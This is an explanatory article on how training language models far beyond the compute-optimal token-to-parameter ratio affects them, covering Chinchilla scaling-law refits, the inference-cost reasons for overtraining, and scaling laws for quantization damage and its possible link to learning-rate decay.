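# How training far beyond compute-optimal token counts changes the internals of language models

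## What it means to train past the compute-optimal point

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, called parameters, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative log probability of that token, so a lower loss means better prediction. The loss depends mostly on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. The ratio D/N, or tokens per parameter, is the usual measure of how far a model has been trained for its size.

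For a fixed amount of compute, one ratio of training tokens to parameters (D/N) gives the lowest loss, and a model trained at that ratio is compute-optimal. The best-known estimate of this ratio is about 20. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, has a ratio of about 1,900. Such models are usually called "overtrained", which is slightly misleading because it suggests overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and does worse on new text. Overtrained models were still improving on new text when their developers stopped training them. The extra tokens may still have changed the models' weights and activations in ways the loss doesn't show. Much of what researchers know about the internals of language models comes from models that were trained far less.

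### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss with a sum of three terms:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The N term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the D term is the penalty for having seen only D tokens. A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to the training runs. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla formula, after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions.

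Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly C ≈ 6ND: about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to change the weights. With C fixed, a larger model therefore has to make do with fewer tokens. Substitute D = C/(6N) into the loss, set the derivative with respect to N to zero, and the condition for the best split is

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

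At that point a 1% larger model and a 1% longer run would lower the loss equally. With fewer parameters than this, the size penalty dominates and compute is better spent on parameters; with more, the data penalty does. Solving for the two quantities gives

$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\quad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\quad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

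If α and β are equal, the optimal N and D both grow as the square root of compute, so the best D/N is the same at every scale. The ratio of 20 comes from the fitted values, not from the algebra.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the optimum without the formula, by reading off which of their runs had the lowest loss at each level of compute. That gave 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 1.5 trillion for one of 67 billion, hence the rule of thumb. Their fitted formula disagreed with it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, and that the fit was at fault, because the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and refitted:

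$$L(N,D) = \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}} + 1.8172$$

With these constants, the closed form gives an optimal D/N of about 22 at 10²¹ FLOPs and about 17 at 10²⁵, so the ratio stays close to 20 across four orders of magnitude of compute.

### How firm the figure of 20 is

The figure has held up to some rechecking. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model dimensions printed beside them. They refitted the law under three interpretations of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. An error that adds the same number of parameters to every model would matter more, because it makes the optimal ratio change with compute. Including or leaving out the embeddings (the table that turns each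 token into a vector) is roughly that kind of error.

The compute-optimal ratio varies with the data and training set-up. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which covers more than 500 models of up to 6.6 billion parameters, puts it at 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend as compute grows. The ratio was about the same for filtered and unfiltered text, so filtering doesn't seem to explain the difference from other estimates, even though a model can learn more from each token of good data.

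The algebra makes the spread less surprising. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents are one third, which reduces the balance condition to D/N = (B/A)³. Because of the cube, a 26% increase in B/A doubles the optimal D/N, and an 18% decrease lowers it from 20 to 11. Modest differences in text, tokenizer or optimizer settings could shift B/A by that much.

The ratio's rough size is more certain than whether it stays constant. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that it falls for larger models. *Skaling* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla form to a different collection of training runs and extrapolated to 2×10²⁵ FLOPs. The fit gave about 380 tokens per parameter, while estimates that don't assume that form gave 20 to 40. Extrapolation is a general weakness of scaling-law studies. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) checked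 whether 24 published studies had trained at enough different token-to-parameter ratios to support predictions outside their range, and 13 had not.

Tokenizers also differ in how many bytes of text a token covers on average, so two models with equal D/N but different tokenizers may have seen quite different amounts of text per parameter. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best model size scales with bytes of data rather than tokens.

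The exact optimum matters little for deciding whether Llama 3 8B is overtrained. Its 1,900 tokens per parameter is far beyond an optimum of 10, 20 or 40, and five times even the outlying estimate of 380. The loss also changes little near the optimum. In small trial runs for *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a family of models trained at about 20 tokens per parameter, the loss barely changed between 20 and 40.

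### Why developers go past it

The 2022 optimum accounts only for training compute. A developer who expects people to use the model also has to supply about 2N operations for every token it processes after training, so a smaller model saves compute for as long as it is in service. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner et al., 2024) gives this saving as the reason developers overtrain models in practice.

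As a rough estimate, the refitted law predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2×10²³ FLOPs. The compute-optimal model for that budget would have about 81 billion parameters and train on 1.5 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.97. The smaller model's predicted loss is 0.05 higher, but it takes about a tenth as much compute to run.

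A comparison at equal quality is perhaps more informative. A compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss of 2.02 would have about 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model takes over five times as much compute to train but only a quarter as much to run, so it makes up the difference after about 11 trillion tokens of use. These numbers are only illustrative. The formula's constants have wide error bars, and they come from training runs that used DeepMind's text, not Meta's, and at most 500 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, the web account of the refit, points out that the formula is still the useful tool here because it gives a loss for any N and D, not just for optimal pairs.

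Repeated sampling adds a second reason. Where a program can check an answer, as with code that must pass tests, a user can let the model try many times and keep a success. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included inference compute when choosing the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D. They fixed separate compute budgets for training, 6ND, and inference, 2Nk, where k is the number of attempts, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. They modelled the outcome in two ways, by adding a term G/k^γ to the Chinchilla loss and by predicting pass@k directly, and fitted both to 106 checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) with 5 million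 to 901 million parameters. In both versions, the optimum was far above 20 tokens per parameter.

They also trained 21 overtrained models to test the prediction. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, the best of these had 37 million parameters and reached 49.9%, against 27.3% for the best conventional choice, a model with 455 million parameters. Training each took 2.56×10¹⁹ FLOPs, with roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter for the small model and 21 for the large one. The inference budget allowed about 27 attempts with the small model and about two with the large one.

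Overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, though some of the wins were unimpressive. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were 0.14% and 0.07%. The advantage remained after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), but the best D/N was somewhat lower. Roberts and colleagues connect this drop with earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

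The result applies only when there is enough budget for many attempts and someone or something can recognise the right one. A chatbot that answers once gains nothing from pass@27. The models were also tiny, and the 2Nk estimate of inference compute leaves out much of what makes real inference expensive. Still, Roberts and colleagues do show that "compute-optimal" depends on which compute one counts. The term ordinarily counts only training compute, and Llama 3 8B is overtrained in that sense.

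Developers often round a finished model's weights to fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. Kumar and colleagues found that this rounding raises the loss more in overtrained models.

### Where actual models stand

The ratios below are plain division, training tokens over nominal parameter count. The last column divides again by 20.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | D/N | Multiple of 20 |
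|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280B | 300B | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 300B | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4T | 20 | 1 |
| Pythia 12B | 12B | 300B | 25 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7B | 2T | 290 | 14 |
| Pythia 410M | 410M | 300B | 730 | 37 |
| Gemma 7B | 7B | 6T | 860 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9B | 8T | 890 | 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 15T | 1,900 | 94 |
| Pythia 70M | 70M | 300B | 4,300 | 210 |

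The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse. Llama 2 7B has a ratio of about 290, which is about 14 times the recommended ratio, but Roberts and colleagues give 290 as the multiple. They make the same mistake for the two Gemma models.

Much of the work on the internals of language models uses Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, a fiftieth as many as Llama 3. Pythia 70M still has more than twice as many training tokens per parameter (D/N) as Llama 3 8B, so the small Pythia models are not undertrained by that measure, though people often call them undertrained because of their token count. Pythia 12B, trained on the same text, is close to compute-optimal. Attributing an odd finding in Pythia 70M to too little training is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean too few tokens or too few tokens per parameter.

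For models this small, it is debatable whether N should include the embeddings. The smallest model in the Chinchilla study had a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens and vectors of length 512, so its embedding table took up about 16 million of its 42 million parameters. Leaving the embeddings out, as Kumar and colleagues do, would raise Pythia 70M's ratio of training tokens to parameters even further.

Controlled experiments tend to reach extreme ratios of tokens to parameters (D/N) by using small models. Kumar and colleagues went up to a D/N of about 1,000 with models of at most 220 million parameters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* includes 7-billion-parameter models that it classes as overtrained, but their training stopped at 1.4 trillion tokens, a D/N of about 200. It is an open question how much a tiny model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter has in common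 with an 8-billion-parameter model trained at the same ratio.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The network keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. This vector starts as the token's embedding. Each layer uses it to compute a result and adds that result back to it, so the vector after the last layer is the sum of the embedding and every layer's result. The network turns that final vector into probabilities for the next token. In Chinchilla, the vector had 8,192 entries, which are called channels.

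A normalization step rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each channel by a learned factor. Doubling the whole stream therefore barely changes the layer's input, but making one channel very large shrinks all the others in that input.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query vector q for the current token and key vectors k for that token and the earlier ones. The weight that the current token i puts on token j is

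$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the vectors. The head then averages a third set of vectors, the values, with these weights. Since the weights always add up to one, a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to put its attention somewhere. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own.

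The last ingredient belongs to training and not to the network. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. It normally rises from near zero during a short warmup and comes down towards the end, and the two common schedules differ in how it comes down. A cosine schedule lowers the rate η gradually over the whole run of T steps, following half a cosine wave:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{max}-\eta_{min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

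A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it in a short final phase. Unlike a cosine schedule, which requires setting the length of the run in advance, it lets a developer decide late when to stop, or take a checkpoint from the constant phase and run the final decay from there.

### What else changes in a longer run

Comparing an early and a late checkpoint of one model does not isolate the effect of more training tokens, because the checkpoints also differ in several other ways.

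One difference between a mid-run checkpoint and a finished model is the learning rate. Halfway through a cosine schedule it is still about half its peak, and by the end it is close to its minimum. Lowering the learning rate itself reduces the loss, so a mid-run checkpoint looks worse than a model whose schedule was planned for that number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues made this point against the earlier scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues (2020), which had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. They thought the bias helped to explain the disagreement. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that decay had little effect on the estimated optimum, and attributed part of the disagreement to a warmup that was too long for the small models. The loss of a single mid-run checkpoint is still biased, though, and the bias can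 reverse a comparison. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared AdamW with Adam, AdamW finished ahead but trailed until about 80% of the way through the cosine schedule.

Then there is weight decay, a small pull of every weight towards zero. In the usual form of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is a constant the developer picks. If nothing else acted on a weight, the fraction left after T steps would be about

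$$\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\Big)$$

With a constant learning rate η of 0.0003 and weight decay λ of 0.1, for example, a weight would shrink to about 37% of its value every 33,000 steps from decay alone. A run ten times as long at the same settings includes ten times as many of these intervals, so the weights have more time to lose the influence of their starting values and reach a balance between decay and gradient updates. A change in the size of the weights late in training could come from this process as easily as from the training text.

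The training text may change too. Developers often save their best material, such as mathematics or carefully filtered documents, for the last phase, when the learning rate also falls. A longer run also needs more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on the same collection as Gopher but changed the proportions of its sources because they needed more than four times as many tokens. They also changed the tokenizer and the optimizer, so the two models differ in more than N and D.

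Comparing finished models of different sizes avoids using checkpoints from an unfinished learning-rate schedule, but it introduces model size (N) as a confound. The Pythia models were all trained on the same number of tokens (D), so their range of 25 to 4,300 tokens per parameter comes entirely from differences in size. A trend along that range could be an effect of D/N or of model size alone.

One better design uses warmup-stable-decay. Researchers take checkpoints at several token counts and give each the same final learning-rate decay on the same text, which solves the schedule problem and most of the data problem. Another is that of Roberts and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each token budget, with a cosine schedule fitted to that budget and the same corpus, batch size and peak learning rate throughout. Neither design holds the total weight decay constant, because a longer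 run at the same settings takes more steps. Reducing λ to compensate would keep the total constant but weaken the decay at each step.

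## The 2024 scaling laws for damage from quantization

Developers usually store a trained model's weights as 16-bit numbers, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes. Post-training quantization rounds the finished weights to fewer bits without retraining the model. At 4 bits, the same model takes up a little over 4 gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop. The rounding makes the model's predictions somewhat worse, and the resulting increase in loss is called the quantization loss. In 2024, two groups of researchers fitted formulas to this loss and found that it grows with the number of training tokens. That would mean long training changes the weights in a way that doesn't show up in the loss measured before quantization.

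### Rounding a row of weights

An integer of b bits can take 2^b values, which is 16 values at 4 bits and 8 at 3 bits. To represent weights with such integers, the software needs a scale s, the distance between neighbouring values. A simple scheme assigns the largest integer to the largest weight in the row:

$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1},\qquad q = \mathrm{round}(w/s),\qquad \hat{w} = s\,q$$

The file stores the integers q and the scale, and the program multiplies each integer by the scale to get an approximate weight ŵ. For a row of six weights whose largest is 0.70, the scale is 0.70/7 = 0.10 at 4 bits and 0.70/3 ≈ 0.23 at 3 bits.

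| Weight | 4-bit integer | Restored | Error | 3-bit integer | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 3 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.01 | −1 | −0.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.26 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| −0.58 | −6 | −0.60 | −0.02 | −2 | −0.47 | 0.11 |

The root-mean-square error is 0.026 at 4 bits and 0.075 at 3 bits. Kurt (2026) explains in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* that errors spread evenly over a step of width s have a variance of s²/12, so each extra bit cuts the variance to roughly a quarter. Going from 4 bits to 3 changes the variance a bit more, increasing it 5.4-fold, because the step widens by a factor of 7/3.

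One large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole row. If the 0.70 were 1.40, the 4-bit step would double for the other five weights too. Quantization software therefore usually splits the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on personal computers, uses blocks of 32 weights in its older formats. The scales take up space, so a "4-bit" file uses somewhat more than 4 bits per weight.

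Plain rounding handles each weight alone, although what the next layer receives is a sum over many weights, in which errors can cancel. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, made use of this. Their method looks for the rounded matrix Ŵ that minimises

$$\|WX-\hat{W}X\|_2^2$$

where W is the layer's original weight matrix and X holds the layer's inputs for a small sample of text. Suppose that in the example the inputs belonging to −0.04 and 0.26 are always equal, so that only the weights' sum, 0.22, matters. Rounding them separately gives 0 + 0.30, which is 0.08 too high. GPTQ rounds −0.04 to 0, notes that this added 0.04, and subtracts 0.04 from the other weight before rounding it. The 0.26 becomes 0.22 and then 0.20, and the sum is only 0.02 too low, even though the second weight is now further from its original value.

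In a real layer the inputs are only partly correlated. GPTQ takes the size of each correction from the inverse of the Hessian H = 2XXᵀ, the matrix of second derivatives of the output error. After rounding weight w_q, it adds to the weights still waiting

$$\delta = -\frac{w_q-\mathrm{quant}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q}$$

Earlier methods of this kind searched for the best weight to round next. Frantar and colleagues found that rounding weights in a fixed order works nearly as well on large layers, and this made GPTQ fast enough to quantize a 175-billion-parameter model in about four GPU hours. Both 2024 studies used GPTQ.

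### The first formula

Kumar and colleagues gave the first general statement of the claim. They trained 465 models with 30 to 220 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, which took D/N up to nearly 1,000. The number 465 makes the evidence on this question look larger than it is, because most of the runs varied the numerical precision used during training. With four model sizes and five token counts, there were at most 20 combinations of N and D among models trained at the usual 16 bits. Kumar and colleagues quantized those models with GPTQ and fitted the quantization loss δ as

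$$\delta(N,D,P) = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma}$$

where P is the number of bits after rounding and C is a fitted constant. The exponents were 0.507 for tokens and 0.344 for parameters, with γ = 0.591. Ten times as many tokens therefore multiplies the quantization loss by 3.2, and ten times as many parameters divides it by 2.2. Removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4, about as much as the squared rounding error grows between 4 and 3 bits.

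Because the two exponents are fairly close, Kumar and colleagues describe the formula as an approximate power law in D/N. The approximation is good within their range of sizes and gets worse outside it. The formula can be rewritten as

$$\delta \propto \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.507} N^{0.163}$$

and the leftover factor of N is 2.5 times larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for one with 30 million. By this formula, then, two models with the same D/N don't suffer equally, and the larger one loses more. This matters because researchers usually reach extreme ratios with tiny models.

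The formula also implies that more training can eventually make a quantized model worse. Its total loss is the Chinchilla loss plus δ. Additional tokens lower the Chinchilla data term, B/D^β, by less and less, while δ keeps rising. Setting the two rates of change equal gives the turning point:

$$D_{crit} = \left(\frac{\beta B\,N^{\gamma_N}e^{P/\gamma}}{\gamma_D\,C}\right)^{\frac{1}{\gamma_D+\beta}}$$

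Beyond D_crit, the 16-bit model still improves with every token, but its rounded copy gets worse. Kumar and colleagues observed this reversal in their smallest model. With the fitted constants, each additional bit raises D_crit by a factor of about 5.4. Ten times as many parameters raises it only 2.2-fold, so a larger model reaches D_crit after more tokens but at a lower D/N. At 8 bits, the formula gives a D_crit of more tokens than anyone would train on. Kumar and colleagues expect the damage to become noticeable at around 5 bits in models with a D/N far above 1,000, and to dominate below 5 bits.

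The same pattern appeared with plain rounding and with AWQ, a method that rescales weights before rounding to protect those that matter most for the layer's typical inputs. It also appeared in the 30-million-parameter model with a linear learning-rate schedule instead of a cosine one. Both schedules lower the learning rate, so this check doesn't rule out that the decay causes some of the damage. Models trained at low precision lost less when rounded afterwards, so a model's sensitivity to rounding depends on the precision it was trained at as well as on N and D.

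### The Pythia checkpoints

In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, first posted in 2024, Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025) reached much the same conclusion from larger, existing models. They chose 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The last checkpoint came after about 206 billion tokens, where Pythia's training text starts to repeat. They quantized every checkpoint to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ and measured the loss on 1,000 web texts. The paper's total of over 1,500 quantized checkpoints counts every quantized copy, while its main fit uses 120 checkpoints from six training runs.

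The fit, with N again excluding embeddings, is

$$\delta(N,D,P) = \frac{0.017\,D^{0.5251}}{N^{0.2261}\,P^{5.4967}}$$

The exponent on tokens in Ouyang and colleagues' formula is almost the same as the 0.507 that Kumar and colleagues found, although the two studies used different models, model sizes and training text. Quantization loss depends on a power of the number of bits in Ouyang's formula and on an exponential in Kumar's, but the two give similar results between 4 and 3 bits. Going from 4 bits to 3 increases the loss 4.9-fold by Ouyang's formula and 5.4-fold by Kumar's. Ouyang and colleagues note that other forms might fit about as well.

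The formulas differ most in the effect of model size. If the exponent on N is only 0.226, quantization loss at a fixed D/N grows as N^0.30, so an 8-billion-parameter model would have about five times the quantization loss of a 30-million-parameter one. D/N alone would then predict the damage poorly, and total tokens would matter more than the ratio suggests.

The results for the 12-billion-parameter model were nearly identical on Wikipedia text. AWQ and a third method, bitsandbytes, gave the same upward trend with somewhat different constants. The same form of equation also fitted the Spectra, Llama and Qwen models, for which Ouyang and colleagues estimated new constants. These fits support the form of the equation but don't show that the Pythia constants apply to Llama 3.

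Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model for each token count, but most of the Pythia measurements come from partway through a run, so they mix the effect of more tokens with the effect of a falling learning rate.

### An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits

For N = 8 billion and P = 4, the denominator of the Pythia formula is 173 × 2,039, or about 354,000. With 160 billion training tokens, the compute-optimal amount at 20 per parameter, D^0.5251 is about 764,000, and

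$$\delta = \frac{0.017\times 764{,}000}{354{,}000} \approx 0.04$$

δ is measured in nats, the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms. With Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, D^0.5251 rises to about 8.3 million and δ to 0.40. A loss increase of 0.04 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by a geometric average of 0.96, and an increase of 0.40 multiplies it by 0.67. Subtracting the embeddings from the 8 billion parameters would change δ by only about 3%.

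Increasing the training data from 160 billion to 15 trillion tokens lowers the 16-bit loss of such a model by much less than that, about 0.13 nats according to the refitted Chinchilla law. If both formulas held, the 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B would be worse than the 4-bit version of a model of the same size trained on about a hundredth of the text, and further training would start to make the 4-bit model worse at about 600 billion tokens. These estimates are rough because they combine formulas fitted to two different collections of text.

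Most measured rises in loss from quantizing Llama 3 8B are well below 0.40. *An Empirical Study of LLaMA3 Quantization* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests a range of quantization methods on the model, and the developers of llama.cpp publish their own results on a documentation page titled *Perplexity*. Both sources report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so the rise in loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the quantized model's perplexity to the original's. Among the test datasets, WikiText-2 consists of Wikipedia articles and C4 of filtered web pages.

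| Source | 4-bit method | Test text | 16-bit perplexity | 4-bit perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | q4_K_M (newer format) | WikiText-2 | 6.23 | 6.41 | 0.03 |
| llama.cpp | q4_0 (older format) | WikiText-2 | 6.23 | 6.70 | 0.07 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPTQ, blocks of 128 | WikiText-2 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 0.06 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPTQ, blocks of 128 | C4 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 0.12 |
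| Huang and colleagues | GPTQ, no blocks | WikiText-2 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 0.14 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPTQ, no blocks | C4 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 0.25 |
| Huang and colleagues | Plain rounding, blocks of 128 | WikiText-2 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 0.33 |
| Huang and colleagues | Plain rounding, no blocks | C4 | 9.2 | 14.0 | 0.42 |

Only plain rounding comes near the predicted figure. With GPTQ, the method the formula is based on, the measured rise is between 0.06 and 0.25. The C4 results are probably fairer, because Huang and colleagues calibrated every method on a sample of WikiText-2. The formula has no term for block size, although using blocks roughly halves the damage.

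Part of the gap comes from the loose use of "4-bit". By file size, llama.cpp's q4_K_M format averages about 4.9 bits per weight. Putting 4.9 into the formula lowers the prediction to 0.13 nats, which is still more than four times the measured 0.03. The formula also overestimates the rise for a 3-bit format that averages about 3.6 bits per weight. It predicts 0.67 nats, but Kurt measured 0.20 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later version tuned to follow instructions.

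Even a small rise in loss can come with noticeably lower test scores. In that 3-bit format, Kurt found that the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.6% to 68.3%. At 4 bits, Huang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's average on five common-sense tests fell from 68.6% to 67.3% when GPTQ was used with blocks, and to 64.8% when it was used without blocks.

The formula is better at comparing models. It implies that quantization should do 2.8 times as much damage to Llama 3 8B as to Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. The llama.cpp developers quantized both models with the same software. The damage to Llama 3 was twice as large in the q4_K_M format (0.028 against 0.014 nats) and over four times as large in the coarser q2_K format, which by file size averages about 3.2 bits per weight for Llama 3 8B. The formula therefore gets the direction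 and rough size of the difference right. But the two models also differ in tokenizer, training text and some details of architecture, so token count may not explain all of the difference.

The constants in the scaling law are less reliable than the rest of it. Ouyang and colleagues also fitted each method's 4-bit results separately. Extrapolated to Llama 3's 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, these fits predict a loss increase of 0.41 nats for GPTQ, 0.24 for AWQ and 0.74 for bitsandbytes. Llama 3 was trained on 73 times as many tokens as the last Pythia checkpoint in the study, so a small error in a fitted exponent produces a large error in the prediction.

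### Why longer training might make rounding more harmful

Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model packs more information into its weights as it trains on more text, so the same rounding error destroys more information. This is an intuition, since they measured how rounding affected the loss but not how much information the weights stored, for instance in bits per parameter.

In an appendix marked as speculative, Kumar and colleagues add two more ideas, which they did not test in their models. One is that sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss curves around the trained weights, may keep increasing for a very long time in language models. In other settings, researchers have seen it rise during training and then level off. The other is that networks may build later features out of earlier ones, as they do in some simple mathematical problems. Rounding that damages an early feature would then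 damage everything built on it, and a model trained for longer would have more built on top.

Ouyang and colleagues plotted sampled weights at neighbouring checkpoints and found that the weights changed a lot early in training and very little late, often only in the third or fourth decimal place. They argue that an early model has to work despite large changes in its weights, which makes it robust to rounding, while rounding a late model pushes its weights well outside the range they have recently covered. They also propose that late training relies on fine differences between weights, which low precision erases.

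Weight changes were observed to shrink during training, but their link to rounding damage is conjecture. A low learning rate can keep a weight from moving much, whether or not moving it further would raise the loss. Showing that late models are more fragile requires disturbing early and late weights by the same amount and comparing how much the loss rises.

Rounding doesn't do that, because the size of the error depends on the weights. For small errors around a well-trained model, the rise in loss is approximately

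$$\delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\top}H_L\,e$$

where e is the list of rounding errors and H_L is the Hessian of the model's own loss. Longer training could increase δ by making the loss curve more steeply, which is what the proposed explanations are about. It could also do so by making the errors larger, for example if a few weights grew and widened the steps for their neighbours. A formula fitted only to the loss can't tell these apart.

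Ouyang and colleagues also trained models of 120 million and 1.2 billion parameters in the style of BitNet, a design whose weights take only three values throughout training, and compared them with 16-bit versions. The BitNet models kept up at first, then fell behind, the smaller one sooner. This fits the idea that low-precision weights can store only a limited amount of information. But it provides little evidence about late weight changes and rounding, because these models had coarse weights from the start and were not rounded after training.

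### The forecast for 100 trillion tokens

Ouyang and colleagues proposed using quantization loss to judge how fully trained a model is, with a value near zero meaning undertrained. Measurements of Llama 3 8B make this method hard to trust. The model's loss rises by 0.06 nats at 4 bits, which by their main formula corresponds to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 400 billion tokens, but Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion.

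*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) also used its formulas to forecast the damage to future models. Training sets for models of about 7 billion parameters had grown fifty-fold in four years, from 300 billion tokens for a GPT-3 model in 2020 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. The paper extended that trend and considered it very likely that models in 2025 and 2026 would be trained on up to 100 trillion tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on that many tokens, the main formula gives a quantization loss of 1.1 nats at 4 bits and 5.4 at 3 bits. For a 405-billion-parameter model, it gives 0.44 nats at 4 bits. The paper concluded that low-bit quantization might not work well for future models.

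The forecast extends to almost 500 times the largest token count in the Pythia data, and the same formula already predicted too much damage for Llama 3. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B provides a partial check at a somewhat higher token count than Llama 3's, about 36 trillion. The formula predicts that quantizing it to 4.125 bits per weight will raise its loss by about 0.5 nats. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports GPTQ perplexities at that precision that correspond to increases of 0.04 nats on WikiText-2 and 0.03 on C4. Llama 2 7B, trained on an eighteenth as many tokens, had increases of 0.04 and 0.10 in the same tests. Qwen3-8B was trained further as a chat assistant and differs from Llama 2 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of token count, but any such effect was small enough for other differences between the models to hide it.

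## Learning-rate decay as a cause of quantization damage

Both 2024 formulas attribute the growth of quantization loss to training tokens, but the learning rate was also changing, and not only in the Pythia runs. Kumar and colleagues let every model finish its schedule, but their longer runs spent more steps at low learning rates. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025; ICLR 2026), Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping argue that learning-rate decay is the main cause of the damage. They studied the training histories of published models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, along with smaller runs of their own. They suggest that a falling learning rate moves the weights to a region where the loss curves more steeply, so rounding them increases the loss more.

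### What a small change to the weights costs

Let θ be the list of all the weights in a model and L(θ) its loss. If rounding changes the weights by a small amount Δ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss:

$$L(\theta+\Delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

The gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H describes how those slopes change as the weights move. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that the gradient is small after long pretraining, so the quadratic term dominates. Rounding also moves some weights up and others down, so the contributions to the gradient term largely cancel. What remains is

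$$\delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

The loss curves independently along each eigenvector of the Hessian H, and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. Moving the weights a distance r along an eigenvector raises the loss by ½λr². Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue.

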